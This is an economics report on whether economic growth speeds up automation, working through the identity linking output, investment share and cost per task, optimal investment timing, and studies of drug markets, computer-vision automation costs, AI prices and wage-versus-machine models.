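# Economic Growth, the Relative Cost of Automation, and Whether Automation Speeds Up

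## The argument and its arithmetic

Automation is the transfer of a task from people to machines or software. It costs money because somebody has to design the machine or write the program, test it and put it to work. Economists have mostly asked how automation affects economic growth, the yearly increase in what an economy produces. Growth by itself might also speed up automation, because a richer society can afford more of it.

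The simplest argument that economic growth speeds up automation assumes that the price of automating a task is fixed. Suppose each task costs $10 billion to automate. That is 1% of output for an economy that produces $1 trillion a year, and 0.01% for one that produces $100 trillion. If both spend the same fraction of output on automation, the larger economy can automate a hundred times as many tasks each year. As an economy grows, the number of tasks it can automate each year therefore gradually rises. This reasoning is valid as long as the price stays fixed and the fraction spent on automation does not fall, but neither condition is guaranteed.

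### Tasks, investment and output

One family of economic models divides production into many pieces of work, called tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, uses a version from the economist Joseph Zeira in which one unit of labour produces one unit of a task until the task is automated, after which one unit of capital produces it instead. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the examples of threshing grain, which farmers once did by hand and combine harvesters now do, and fitting tyres in a car plant.

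Treating automation as something a society buys is a modelling choice. Aghion and his co-authors assume that the automated fraction of tasks grows along a preset path, regardless of spending. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, the economy has a fixed range of tasks, and the more it invests, the larger the fraction that machines can do. The same investment also puts more "digital workers" on tasks that machines already do, so not all AI spending goes towards automating new tasks. In the arithmetic below, the investment share is the fraction of output spent on developing and installing automation, excluding running costs.

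"Richer" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to output or wealth. Output is the value of what an economy produces in a year, its GDP, adjusted for inflation. Wealth is the stock of assets a society owns, such as houses, shares and machines. According to UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026), personal wealth in 56 markets rose by 10.8% in 2025 when measured in US dollars, partly because financial markets did well and partly because the dollar fell. World output grows at roughly 3% a year. Output is the right measure here because automation uses engineers' time, chips and electricity, which must come out of what the economy can produce that year, and higher house prices supply none of them. Rising share prices may well make it easier for firms to raise money for automation, but that changes the fraction of output they invest rather than output itself.

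An economy that grows at a steady 3% a year adds $3 trillion in a year when its output is $100 trillion and $6 trillion when its output is $200 trillion. The yearly additions get bigger while the growth rate stays the same. Much of the confusion about whether things are "speeding up" comes from mixing up these two measures.

### The identity

The whole argument fits in one line:

tasks automated per year = investment share × output ÷ cost per task

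or, in symbols, *a* = *sY*/*c*. This is an identity, true by definition. If a society spends *sY* on automating tasks and the average task costs *c*, then *sY*/*c* is the number it automates, whatever the reasons behind the spending or the cost. Growth rates turn the multiplication into addition:

growth of the pace = growth of the investment share + growth of output − growth of the cost per task

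The sum is exact for continuously compounded rates and close enough for small yearly percentages. Output here means total output, so growth from adding people has the same effect as growth from making each person more productive, as long as the cost per task is the same in both cases.

If the investment share and the cost per task stay fixed, the pace of automation grows exactly as fast as output. A 1% increase in output means 1% more tasks automated each year, an elasticity of one. In this report, "wealth effect" means only the increase in pace that comes from a larger economy alone. (Economists ordinarily use the phrase for the extra spending of people whose houses or shares have gained value.) The same effect appears in the relative cost of automation, the ratio *c*/*Y*. If *c* stays fixed while *Y* doubles, the relative cost halves, and the same fraction of output buys the automation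 of twice as many tasks.

A hypothetical economy has an output of $100 trillion, grows 3% a year, spends 1% of output on automation and pays $10 billion to automate each task. It therefore spends $1 trillion and automates 100 tasks a year. The growth rate is realistic. The International Monetary Fund's July 2026 forecast, as reported by the Australian Industry Group (2026), is that the world economy will grow 3.0% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. The 1% share is at least plausible. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put US spending on information-processing equipment, which partly overlaps with automation, at under 2% of GDP. The $10 billion is made up, because there is no list of prices for automating tasks.

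What happens next depends almost entirely on the cost.

| Cost per task | Growth of the pace | Time to double | Tasks per year after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3% a year | about 23 years | about 210 |
| Rises 3% a year | none | never | 100 |
| Falls 10% a year | about 14% a year | about 5 years | about 2,900 |

If the cost of automation is constant, the wealth effect accounts for the whole increase in pace. If the cost rises 3% a year, as it might if automation is mostly the work of engineers whose pay keeps up with the economy, the rising cost exactly cancels the wealth effect. In the falling-cost case, the pace doubles in about five years. Economic growth supplies only a little over a fifth of that acceleration, though it would be easy to give it more credit. If output did not grow at all, the pace would still double in under seven years.

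### What "speeding up" can mean

"Automation is speeding up" may mean any of three things. It may mean that society automates more tasks this year than last. It may mean that what Jones and Tonetti call the automation rate is rising, which is the fraction of the tasks still done by people that machines take over in a year. Or it may mean that the growth rate of the whole economy is rising.

The claim about growth itself has variants. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, the longer first version of their survey, distinguish a permanent one-time increase in the growth rate, like the one the Industrial Revolution brought, from a growth rate that keeps rising. Aghion and his co-authors split the second case into two types. In a "Type I" growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date, while in a "Type II" explosion, output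 becomes infinite at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek note that physics rules out a literal Type II explosion, but an economy could follow such a path for a while before running into limits like land or energy.

The pace of automation and the automation rate need not change together. Suppose people still do 10,000 tasks, and society automates 100 of them this year. If it continues to automate 100 a year, it will automate them all in a century, and the automation rate will rise from 1% to 100% even though the pace is constant. If the automation rate stays at 1%, the pace falls every year, halving in about 69 years, and some tasks always remain. If the pace grows at 3% a year, as it does under a pure wealth effect, society automates the last task in about 47 years.

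In the standard models, economic growth depends on the automation rate, meaning the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Aghion and colleagues model an economy in which this rate is constant, and output settles into steady exponential growth without accelerating. This result depends on tasks being complements, so that the tasks that still need people limit total output. Each time the number of those tasks halves, the same workforce can do twice as much of each. Halving at regular intervals therefore raises output by the same percentage each time, provided there are enough machines to do the rest. Jones and Tonetti calculate that an automation rate of *x* adds *x*/(1 − σ) to the yearly growth of labour's effective productivity, at least when people are equally good at all the remaining tasks. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks (how readily more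 of one makes up for less of another). With their preferred σ of 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7% adds about 2.4 percentage points.

A rising pace of automation is therefore hard to combine with steady growth. On a closed list, a rising pace means automating more tasks each year while fewer remain. The automation rate, which is the share of remaining tasks automated each year, must then rise, and in these models growth tends to rise with it.

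The number of tasks automated can rise every year without accelerating economic growth if new tasks keep appearing. In the example of 10,000 tasks, suppose that 400 new ones appear in the first year, and that this number grows by 3% each year after. Society automates 100 tasks in the first year, which leaves people with 10,300. The next year it automates 103, which is again 1% of the tasks people still do. The number automated can grow at 3% a year indefinitely while the automation rate stays at 1%, so the economy's growth rate need not change. Aghion and colleagues credit Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo with this sort of explanation for the stability of modern growth, in which people perhaps invent new tasks about as quickly as they automate old ones.

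Some economists question whether seemingly new tasks are really new. Jones and Tonetti deliberately keep their list of tasks fixed, because when every task is essential, adding a task adds another possible limit on production. They prefer to treat a satellite-guided tractor as a new way of doing an old task, tilling the soil. Trammell and Korinek cite web development and data science as work that did not exist before, but they also suggest that most white-collar professions could be seen as specialised forms of the scribe's work.

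The theory needs some stabilising force to fit the historical record. In Zeira's original model, which leaves out the bottlenecks, every increase in the automated share of tasks raises the long-run growth rate, so two centuries of automation should have produced ever faster growth. Yet Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, puts growth in US output per person at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years, which compounds to a nearly twentyfold increase. The population also grew several times over, so total output, which the identity uses, rose far more than twentyfold. If the investment share and the cost per task had stayed constant, the pace of automation would have risen by the same factor as total output, while growth per person stayed at about 2%.

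Whether the pace actually rose is a separate question. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines performed 33% of tasks in the US private business sector in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The other columns in the table below are calculated from these four figures.

| Period | Share of tasks automated | Pace (percentage points of the list per year) | Automation rate (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
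| 1950–1975 | 33% to 55% | 0.88 | 1.6% |
| 1975–2000 | 55% to 72% | 0.68 | 1.9% |
| 2000–2023 | 72% to 81% | 0.39 | 1.7% |

The pace of automation therefore fell by more than half, while the automation rate hardly changed. If the 1950–1975 pace had continued, every task on the list would have been automated by about 2026. According to the identity, the pace fell either because the cost per task rose faster than total spending on automation, or because that spending shrank, which is hard to believe of an economy that grew so much. In either case, something outweighed any boost that the wealth effect gave to automation.

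The argument relies heavily on these four numbers, and they are uncertain. OpenAI's Deep Research, a language model, drew up the lists of tasks and judged how far each task was automated in each period. The instructions called for tasks that already existed at mid-century, so automation of anything newer does not count. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and the paper preliminary. In the baseline for private business, they estimate that machines improve faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. When they halve the automation rate, that estimate drops to 0.1. The contrast between a falling pace and a steady automation rate is more reliable than the levels, because on a list to which no tasks are added, a steady rate means fewer tasks are automated each year.

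Output enters the identity directly, but growth can also affect the investment share and what each dollar buys. As the economy grows, companies can spread one-off costs over more sales, wages rise relative to the price of machines, and research budgets increase. Automation also raises output, and some of the extra output can fund more automation.

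## When a one-off cost of automation becomes worth paying

Much of the cost of automation comes before the machine does any work. A supermarket chain must pay engineers to write and test software that checks its shelves, and the cost is roughly the same whether ten shops use the software or a thousand. The saving in wages, however, grows with every shop. A project that loses money in a small market can therefore make money in a large one with the same technology.

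The one-off cost of automation includes the engineers' bill and any revenue a factory loses while its workers learn to use a new production line. The Dispatch's *The Economics of AI and the Impending Robot Takeover, Part I* (2024) gives the example of electric power, which factories began to adopt in the 1890s but which overtook steam only around 1920. Manufacturers knew a great deal about steam and water power and were reluctant to give up the use of that knowledge.

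### The break-even rule

Suppose that automating a task would save a company $100 million a year at its present size, after paying the machines' running costs. The saving grows 3% a year as the company grows with the economy, and the interest rate is 8%, with both rates net of inflation. A saving that arrives a year later is worth 8% less in today's money because of interest, but it is also 3% larger. Each year's saving is therefore worth about 5% less than the one before. A stream that starts at $100 million a year and shrinks by 5% a year for ever adds up to $100 million ÷ 0.05, or $2 billion. In general:

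value of the project = yearly saving ÷ (interest rate − growth rate)

or *V* = *S*/(*r* − *g*). The formula works only if the interest rate is above the growth rate, and it treats the machine as permanent, so a system that wears out in five years is worth a good deal less.

The project breaks even when *V* equals the one-off cost, *I*. If the cost is $3 billion, a company that invests today loses $1 billion. The yearly saving has to reach $150 million for the project to be worth $3 billion. At 3% growth, that takes about 14 years, even without any new inventions.

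Expected growth matters as well as past growth. The project would be worth only $1.25 billion if the saving stayed at $100 million forever, but $3.3 billion if the saving grew at 5% a year, which would be enough to justify its cost immediately. However, interest rates probably rise when people expect faster growth, which would offset part of the gain.

### The best date to invest

A company that invests in year 14 only gets its money back. If no rival can take the project away, the company does better by waiting longer. Each year of delay costs it that year's saving, but it also keeps the $3 billion for another year and earns 8% on it, which is $240 million. Waiting pays as long as the yearly saving is less than $240 million. The best date to invest is therefore when:

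yearly saving = interest rate × one-off cost

or *S* = *rI*. At 3% growth, the saving takes about 30 years to rise from $100 million to $240 million. The table shows what the company gains from different dates, using continuous compounding.

| Year of investment | Yearly saving | Value of the project | Gain after the $3 billion cost | Gain in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $100 million | $2.0 billion | −$1.0 billion | −$1,000 million |
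| 14 | $152 million | $3.0 billion | about zero | $14 million |
| 20 | $182 million | $3.6 billion | $0.6 billion | $130 million |
| 30 | $246 million | $4.9 billion | $1.9 billion | $174 million |
| 40 | $332 million | $6.6 billion | $3.6 billion | $148 million |

The growth rate does not appear in the rule for the best date to invest, because the company gets the later, larger savings whether it invests this year or next. Growth only determines how soon the saving reaches the level the rule requires. At 6% growth the wait would be about 15 years instead of 30, and at 1.5% it would be nearly 60.

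Companies have a further reason to wait if they expect the one-off cost to fall. Suppose it falls by a fraction *d* each year. Waiting a year then saves both the interest on the cost and the fall in the cost, so the rule becomes *S* = (*r* + *d*)*I*. If the cost falls 10% a year, the yearly saving has to reach 18% of the cost rather than 8%. For a project that still costs $3 billion, that is $540 million instead of $240 million. A company whose saving had just reached $240 million would invest today if it expected the cost to stay the same. If it expected the cost to fall 10% a year, it would wait about six more years, until the cost had fallen to $1.6 billion and the saving had risen to $290 million.

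For projects that are far from worth the investment, falling costs bring investment forward by more than the extra waiting delays it. The company that saves only $100 million a year would invest in about 13 years if costs fell by 10% a year, compared with 30 if they did not fall. If costs keep falling at a steady rate, waiting delays the automation of every task, by about six years in this example, but it need not reduce the number of tasks automated each year. A sudden change in expectations would affect the pace more. If companies came to believe that costs were about to fall much faster, they would put many projects on hold at once, and automation would slow down for a while before it caught up.

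Competition can shorten the wait. If the first company to automate keeps the whole saving for good, a company that waits until year 30 will lose the project to one that automates in year 29, which will lose it to one that automates in year 28. This moves the date earlier, towards year 14, when automating brings no net gain.

### How many tasks are near the threshold

Tasks differ in how much automating them would save and cost. Growth of 3% makes a task worth automating this year only if its saving was already within about 3% of the amount needed to justify the one-off cost. The pace of automation therefore depends on how many tasks are just below that threshold.

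Suppose that every task costs $3 billion to automate and becomes worth automating once it would save $240 million a year. Suppose also that 70 tasks have savings between $120 million and $240 million, spread evenly in percentage terms. Savings double in about 23 years at 3% growth, so about three of these tasks become worth automating each year. If another 70 tasks have savings between $60 million and $120 million, the pace will still be about three a year for the next 23 years, even though the economy will be twice as large. The pace would double only if there were 140 tasks in that lower range. If tasks with smaller savings also cost more to automate, fewer tasks will be close to worth automating than their savings alone suggest.

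This result is less favourable than the identity *a* = *sY*/*c* would give if companies spent a fixed share of output on automation, because they would then automate more tasks each year as output grew. The identity still holds, but the share isn't fixed, since companies pay only for projects that are worth doing. If three projects a year become worth doing and each costs $3 billion, companies spend $9 billion a year on automation however large the economy becomes. The investment share then falls by 3% a year, which exactly cancels the wealth effect. When tasks are evenly spread like this, the pace of automation depends on how fast the economy is growing and not on how rich it already is.

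### What happened when drug markets grew

Medicines are a good test of whether larger markets attract more invention, because a drug costs a great deal to develop but each extra pill usually costs little to make. But causation also runs the other way, because a better drug creates a larger market for itself. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) avoids this problem by using changes in the age of the US population. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs that young people use shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people use grew, regardless of whether the drugs themselves improved.

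Acemoglu and Linn sorted drugs into 33 categories and calculated the share of income each age group spent on each category in the late 1990s. They held those shares fixed and let only each age group's income and size change from 1970 to 2000. This gave them a "potential" market size for each category in each five-year period, which they compared with the number of new drugs the US regulator approved.

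A 1% larger potential market was associated with about 6% more new drugs, including generics (copies of existing drugs). The increase was 3.8% without generics and 3.5% for drugs with an active ingredient new to the US market. These effects look implausibly large, but in a separate dataset actual drug use rose by about 4% for each 1% rise in potential market size. The number of new drugs therefore rose roughly in proportion to the actual market.

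The paper also checks whether its estimates make commercial sense. The average category had sales of $3.9 billion a year, so 2.5% growth added $97.5 million a year, close to the saving in the worked example above. According to the estimates, that growth should bring in about one extra drug. Over a 15-year product life, the added revenue totals about $1.5 billion, against an entry cost of around $800 million. Discounted at 8%, the revenue is worth about $840 million, which still covers the entry cost but leaves almost nothing for making and selling the drug.

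Their theoretical model gives the same threshold as the best-date rule. In the model, companies begin research on a drug only when the yearly profit from it exceeds the interest rate times the expected cost of an improvement. Investing long before the market grows is unprofitable, because a rival would probably have brought out something better by then. In the data, companies did seem to look ahead to some extent. Drugs with new ingredients responded most strongly to market size five years after approval. Since approval comes 10 to 15 years after the research, companies were apparently anticipating demand 10 to 20 years in advance.

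For the question of economic growth, the study's main weakness is that it compares categories with each other. It shows that research moves towards the fastest-growing markets, whereas economic growth enlarges nearly all markets together. The statistical method removes anything that affects every category in the same period, including most of the effect of the country getting richer. When Acemoglu and Linn leave that correction out, a 1% larger market is associated with only 0.2% to 0.4% more new drugs. They caution that other things also changed over those 30 years, so the lower figures are not clean estimates of the effect of growth either. The main result is also somewhat fragile, because it is no longer statistically significant if they drop antibiotics from the sample.

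Other researchers have found smaller effects. Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, measure the market for each class of disease by what patients, insurers and governments are willing to spend while a patent lasts. Their preferred estimate is an elasticity of about 0.25, so doubling the market would bring only about 19% more new drugs. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, study an earlier stage, biomedical research. They find that the change in market size from Medicare Part D, the US programme that insures older people for prescription drugs, had no causal effect on that research over the following decade. Larger markets thus seem to encourage the development of products from existing science more reliably than they encourage new science.

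### One system per firm or one for everyone

A drug company can sell the same pill to everyone who needs it, so whether the pill is worth developing depends on the size of the whole market. A firm that builds software to automate its own warehouse can count only its own savings. If the economy doubles because existing firms double in size, more such projects will be worth their one-off cost. If it doubles because there are twice as many firms of the same size, and each has to build its own system, each firm's saving and cost are the same as before. No additional task then becomes worth automating unless the firms can share the technology or buy it as a service.

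In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how much the one-off cost matters for computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image. In their example, a bakery employs five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera and a trained program could do the checking, but that would save only about $14,000 a year.

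The researchers picked out 420 tasks that rely on sight from a US government database of nearly 20,000 job tasks. They asked people who knew the work how accurate a replacement would have to be, then estimated the cost of building and running a system that accurate, including data, computing and engineering. Engineering costs were the same for every task, at $1.765 million to build the system and about $243,000 a year to maintain it. They assumed a system would last five years and compared its cost with the wages and benefits it would replace.

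On those figures, the engineering needed to build and maintain a system for five years costs about $2.9 million at the study's 5% discount rate, excluding data and computing. A firm recovers that only if it saves about $630,000 a year. About 45 bakeries of the size in the example would have to share one system to save that much.

Tasks worth automating made up only 23% of the pay for vision work when each firm had to build its own system. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If one system could do a given task for the whole country, that 23% rose to 88%, and firms could get most of that gain by sharing systems within their industry.

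The study also indicates roughly how many tasks lie near the threshold. When Svanberg and colleagues doubled the value of every task to the firm, the share worth automating rose only from 23% to 30%. Economic growth of 3% a year would take about 23 years to double those values, even if all of it went into making existing firms larger or their workers better paid, so it would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to the share. They conclude that costs must fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise steadily, which is roughly what happens when tasks are evenly spread.

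Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, describes automation in two phases. Companies first automate the tasks that are already profitable to automate at today's costs, which causes considerable disruption. Progress then slows because the remaining tasks won't be profitable to automate until AI becomes much cheaper or is sold in new ways. A backlog of profitable projects can therefore cause a burst of automation even if new ones aren't appearing any faster.

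The exact percentages are doubtful. The engineering cost came from a single case study of a forecasting system, not a vision system. About 40% of the tasks needed accuracy above 95%, where the researchers had no cost data and so extrapolated. Their projections also assumed that firms automate a task as soon as it becomes cheaper than labour, which leaves out any gain from waiting. The advantage of sharing is much less sensitive to these assumptions, because it comes from spreading a fixed cost over many more workers.

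A later model from an overlapping team, in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It lets firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. In the model, 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating when each firm builds its own system, 96.7% when each industry group shares one and 99.6% when the whole economy does. The two models work differently, and the newer one reuses the older study's data and computing costs, so the 10.8% doesn't show that the economics of automation have worsened since 2024. In both models, sharing a system makes far more difference than any plausible amount of economic growth.

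Sharing is harder in practice than in these calculations. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not be able to find tumours in ultrasound scans, even though the job database groups the two tasks together. Firms may refuse to hand over the images that a supplier needs for training, and someone has to persuade thousands of them to sign up. Svanberg and colleagues simulated gradual growth in the market that each system serves. When the market grew by 20% a year, much automation became worthwhile within a decade. At 5% a year, which is still faster than world output grows, it took several decades.

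### How AI prices have changed

Both computer-vision studies rely on computing prices from early 2023 and assume that a model must be adapted to each task. But firms can now rent general-purpose models for text and code. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, who charge by the token, a short piece of text. A developer pays to train such a model once and spreads the cost over all its customers, so a firm no longer has to be large enough to justify training its own.

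Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute a factor of about three to better algorithms and most of the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were larger and generated more text before answering.

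Zhu finds a much slower decline. He estimates that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a range of roughly 10% to 59%, and did not fall at all between January and July 2026. He could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but his data on this are thin because they rely on token counts from one moment in mid-2026. He also cites Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, which he cannot test with his data.

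Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measure. Gundlach and colleagues track the cheapest models that reach a given score, while Zhu averages over all models on sale. A company with one fixed task to automate can switch to whichever model does it most cheaply, so the faster decline probably better describes its costs, provided that test scores are a fair guide to real work. A company whose task needs the best model available may well pay more over time.

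Falling token prices give a company no reason to delay automating, unlike an expected fall in the one-off cost. The company pays for tokens as it uses them, so it benefits from next year's lower prices even if it automates today. Cheaper tokens also increase the yearly saving, which makes the best date to automate earlier.

For many tasks, the one-off cost may now be the larger obstacle. Svanberg and colleagues tested a case in which data and computing were free and the firm needed only a small engineering team, which cost $165,000 up front and about $123,000 a year. Individual firms would still have found it worthwhile to automate only 49% of vision tasks, measured by pay. Cheaper AI could make more tasks worth automating if a general-purpose model did them without a custom project. The bakery could then check its ingredients for little more than the price of a camera and a subscription,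 and the size of the economy would hardly affect its decision.

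## Rising wages and falling machine prices

Some machines need almost no development before a firm can use them, so the firm faces no large one-off cost. A laundry can order a folding machine from a catalogue, but it will still fold by hand if its workers cost less than the machine. Economic growth can change that comparison because it tends to raise wages, while machines that other machines help to make may stay at the same price or get cheaper.

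*Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) models this comparison. In the model, inventions let firms produce with less labour but require more capital, so a firm adopts a machine only once wages are high enough to justify the extra capital. Wages are higher in more productive countries, so only productive countries adopt the inventions. Adoption then raises their productivity further, which widens the productivity gap between countries.

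*Machines as Engines of Growth*, a later paper by Zeira, describes a feedback loop in which high wages encourage firms to use machines, and the machines raise wages further. The loop starts only if the economy is already productive enough, and monopolies can stifle it by holding wages down.

### A worker and a machine

Suppose a worker costs $40,000 a year, and a machine that does the same job costs $60,000 a year, including interest, wear and upkeep. If wages rise 2% a year and the machine's cost falls 3% a year, both will cost about $47,000 after eight years, and from then on the machine is cheaper. The waiting time is approximately:

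years until the machine is cheaper = ln(machine cost ÷ wage) ÷ (wage growth + yearly fall in machine cost)

| Wages | Machine cost | Years until the machine is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Rise 2% a year | Falls 3% a year | about 8 |
| Constant | Falls 3% a year | about 13 |
| Rise 2% a year | Constant | about 20 |

When both change, wage growth closes about two-fifths of the gap and the cheaper machine closes the rest.

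The same arithmetic gives a pace of automation. Suppose there are 100 jobs in which a machine costs between 0% and 50% more than a worker, spread evenly in percentage terms. Machines become cheaper than workers in about 12 of these jobs a year when wages rise and machine costs fall, and in about 5 a year when only wages rise. As with one-off costs, the pace depends on how fast wages are rising, not on how high they already are.

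This route also depends on growth in output per worker, because only that makes labour expensive. The identity *a* = *sY*/*c* instead uses total output. If an economy doubles in size because its population doubles, wages may not rise at all, and firms would have no new reason to replace workers.

Even then, wages have to rise relative to the cost of the machine, and that cost includes wages too. Suppose that $30,000 of the machine's $60,000 yearly cost is technicians' pay, which also rises 2% a year, and that the other $30,000 stays constant. The machine then becomes cheaper than the worker after about 55 years instead of 20. If technicians' pay made up $40,000 or more of the cost, wage growth alone would never make the machine cheaper.

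### From low wages to widespread automation

In *The Rise of the Machines*, Hémous and Olsen (2022) model a whole economy facing this choice. Each firm makes one product with low-skill and high-skill workers. If the firm has automated its product, it can also use machines in place of low-skill workers. High-skill workers can help make products, invent new ones or work out how to automate existing ones. Every new product starts out unautomated, on the reasoning that unfamiliar work needs human flexibility and machines can take over once it becomes routine.

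In the basic version, machines cost the same to make as other goods, so a 2% rise in inflation-adjusted low-skill wages is also a 2% rise relative to the price of a machine. This matches the row of the table in which only wages change.

A firm automates to increase its profit. In the model:

profit without automation ÷ profit with automation = (1 + *φw*^(*ε*−1))^(−*μ*)

Here *w* is the low-skill wage relative to the price of a machine, *φ* reflects how productive machines are, and *ε* measures how easily machines replace low-skill workers. The exponent *μ* depends on the share of the firm's costs that automation can affect and on how readily customers switch to cheaper products.

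Hémous and Olsen later estimate that *ε* is 4.28 in the United States, and their other estimates imply that *μ* is about 0.86. With those values, if a firm's profit is 8% lower than it would be with automation, the gap grows to 44% when low-skill wages double relative to the cost of replacing the workers, and to 87% when they double again. Steadily rising wages can therefore have little effect on automation for decades and then a large one.

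The economy passes through three phases. In the first, low-skill wages are so low that automation adds little to profits. Nearly all growth comes from new products, low-skill and high-skill wages rise at about the same rate, and labour's share of national income is roughly constant.

As low-skill wages rise, the extra profit from automating grows faster than the cost of automation research, so more high-skill workers move into that research. Firms then automate a larger share of products. High-skill wages grow faster than low-skill wages, labour's share of income falls, and low-skill wages may even fall for a while.

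In the final phase, the profit from automating and the cost of the research grow at the same rate, so higher wages no longer draw more researchers into automation. New products keep arriving unautomated, which keeps the automated share below 100%. It settles at:

automated share = automation rate ÷ (automation rate + growth rate of the number of products)

If the number of products grows 2% a year and firms automate 8% of the products that are not yet automated each year, the automated share settles at 80%. Low-skill wages keep rising in this phase, but more slowly than output.

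In a 2016 draft, Hémous and Olsen conclude from the model that whenever machines could do a job but aren't yet profitable to use, a growing economy will eventually raise wages enough to make them profitable. The model therefore supports the idea that growth causes automation, but it also implies that the resulting acceleration is temporary.

### The model fitted to the United States

Hémous and Olsen fitted an extended version of the model to four US data series for 1963 to 2012: the pay gap between high-skill and low-skill workers, labour's share of income, productivity growth, and the value of equipment and software relative to GDP. They counted college-educated workers as high-skill.

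In the fitted model, firms had automated 2.5% of products in 1963, 20% by 1986 and 64% by 2012. The share rose by about 0.8 percentage points a year from 1963 to 1986 and 1.7 from 1986 to 2012. After 2012 it rises very slowly, eventually approaching 92%.

The model matches average productivity growth and most of the increase in the pay gap. It has labour's share of income falling by 8.7 percentage points, more than the actual 6.6. Its growth in equipment also tapers off towards the end, while the real figure kept rising. Hémous and Olsen got nearly the same parameters using only the first 30 years of data, and the model still predicted the later years well. A version with a constant automated share could not reproduce the data.

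However, the 2.5% and 64% are the shares required for the model to reproduce wages and incomes, not observations. They differ greatly from Jones and Tonetti's estimates, in which 55% of a fixed list of tasks was already automated in 1975.

The fitted model also shows how automation can speed up without economic growth speeding up. Researchers who work on automation are not inventing new products, and a new product earns relatively little until its maker automates it. Both effects reduce the number of new products, which offsets the gain from automation.

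It is less clear how much of the surge came from rising wages. In the extended model, a combination of machines and high-skill workers replaces low-skill workers, and the high-skill workers have a weight of 73% in the combination's cost. If all wages rise 2% a year and the cost of capital is constant, the cost of low-skill labour relative to its replacement rises only about 0.5% a year. At that rate, the gap between $40,000 and $60,000 would take about 75 years to close.

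The actual incentive may have been weaker still, because high-skill wages rose faster. In the model, low-skill labour costs rose about 70% over the 50 years and the pay gap widened by 33%, so high-skill labour costs rose about 126%. With the 73% weight on high-skill labour and a constant cost of capital, the cost of replacing a low-skill worker rose about 81%, more than the 70% rise in the cost of employing one. On this rough calculation, wages gave firms no more reason to automate in 2012 than in 1963.

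The surge after 1963 must then have had other causes within the model. Wages were apparently already high enough in 1963 to make automation attractive, but firms had automated very few products. Hémous and Olsen also assume that automation gets easier as more products are automated, because researchers learn from earlier work. Without that assumption, the automated share follows a very different path from the one that best fits the data. Past growth may have made automation worthwhile, but accumulated knowledge seems to explain the speed of the surge better than further wage growth does.

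### Automation without new inventions

In *The Rise of the Machines*, someone has to invent a way to automate each product. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, show that automation can spread without new inventions. They assume that machines could already do every task at some price. In their example, a burger chain could automate its kitchen but employs cooks because they cost less.

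The process begins when people save part of their income and invest it in machines. The stock of capital then grows faster than the supply of labour, because a person can own any number of machines but can train only themselves, and more training in the same occupation brings diminishing gains. As a result, the cost of using capital falls relative to wages, and firms replace people with machines in one task after another.

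The argument holds only if robots stay cheap as wages rise, and they may not if people build them. Suppose an hour of robot work requires $10 worth of equipment plus half an hour of labour to build and maintain the robot. If people do that labour for $20 an hour, the robot costs $20 an hour, the same as a person. If wages rise to $100 an hour, the robot costs $60. However high wages go, the robot will always cost more than half as much per hour as a person, so firms will never use it for a job that takes it more than twice as long as it takes a person.

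If robots can do the half-hour of labour, the robot's hourly cost, *p*, is $10 + *p*/2, so *p* is $20 at any wage. At a wage of $100, the robot costs a fifth as much as a person, and the ratio continues to fall as wages rise. Ray and Mookherjee call this property self-replication, meaning that robot production will become fully automated once capital is cheap enough, so the price of robots follows the price of capital and not wages. The property fails if an hour of robot work takes more than an hour of other robots' work to produce, because robots then could not sustain their own production at any price.

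Output per person keeps growing without technical progress if self-replication holds and enough people are patient savers. Ray and Mookherjee stress that automation would be gradual, because people may remain much better than robots at some jobs for a long time. Under a few further conditions, labour's share of income falls towards zero, although wages can still rise without limit.

That outcome depends on machines being able to take over every sector fully. It also might not happen if people could keep improving their skills within an occupation without diminishing returns, or if richer customers spent a growing share of their income on things that people make best.

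Here the rate of automation depends on the stock of productive capital as well as on output. Two countries with the same output could automate at different rates if one consumes nearly everything it produces and the other invests in machines.

The model explains why firms adopt machines, but not where the designs for those machines come from. When automating a task first requires an expensive one-off project, cheap robots alone are not enough to automate it.

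### When automation discourages more automation

Automation also changes the wages and capital costs that made it profitable. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Machine and Man* (2015), automating a task moves it from workers to capital, which reduces demand for labour relative to capital. Wages therefore fall relative to the yearly cost of using a machine. This makes the next task less profitable to automate and makes it more profitable to invent new tasks for the cheaper workers.

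In the earlier example, suppose the machine sells for $400,000. With interest at 5% and wear at 10%, it costs $60,000 a year. A burst of automation elsewhere in the economy lowers the worker's pay to $38,000 and raises the interest rate to 6%, so the machine now costs $64,000 a year. If wages then rise 2% a year and the machine's cost falls 3% a year, the firm automates after about ten years instead of eight.

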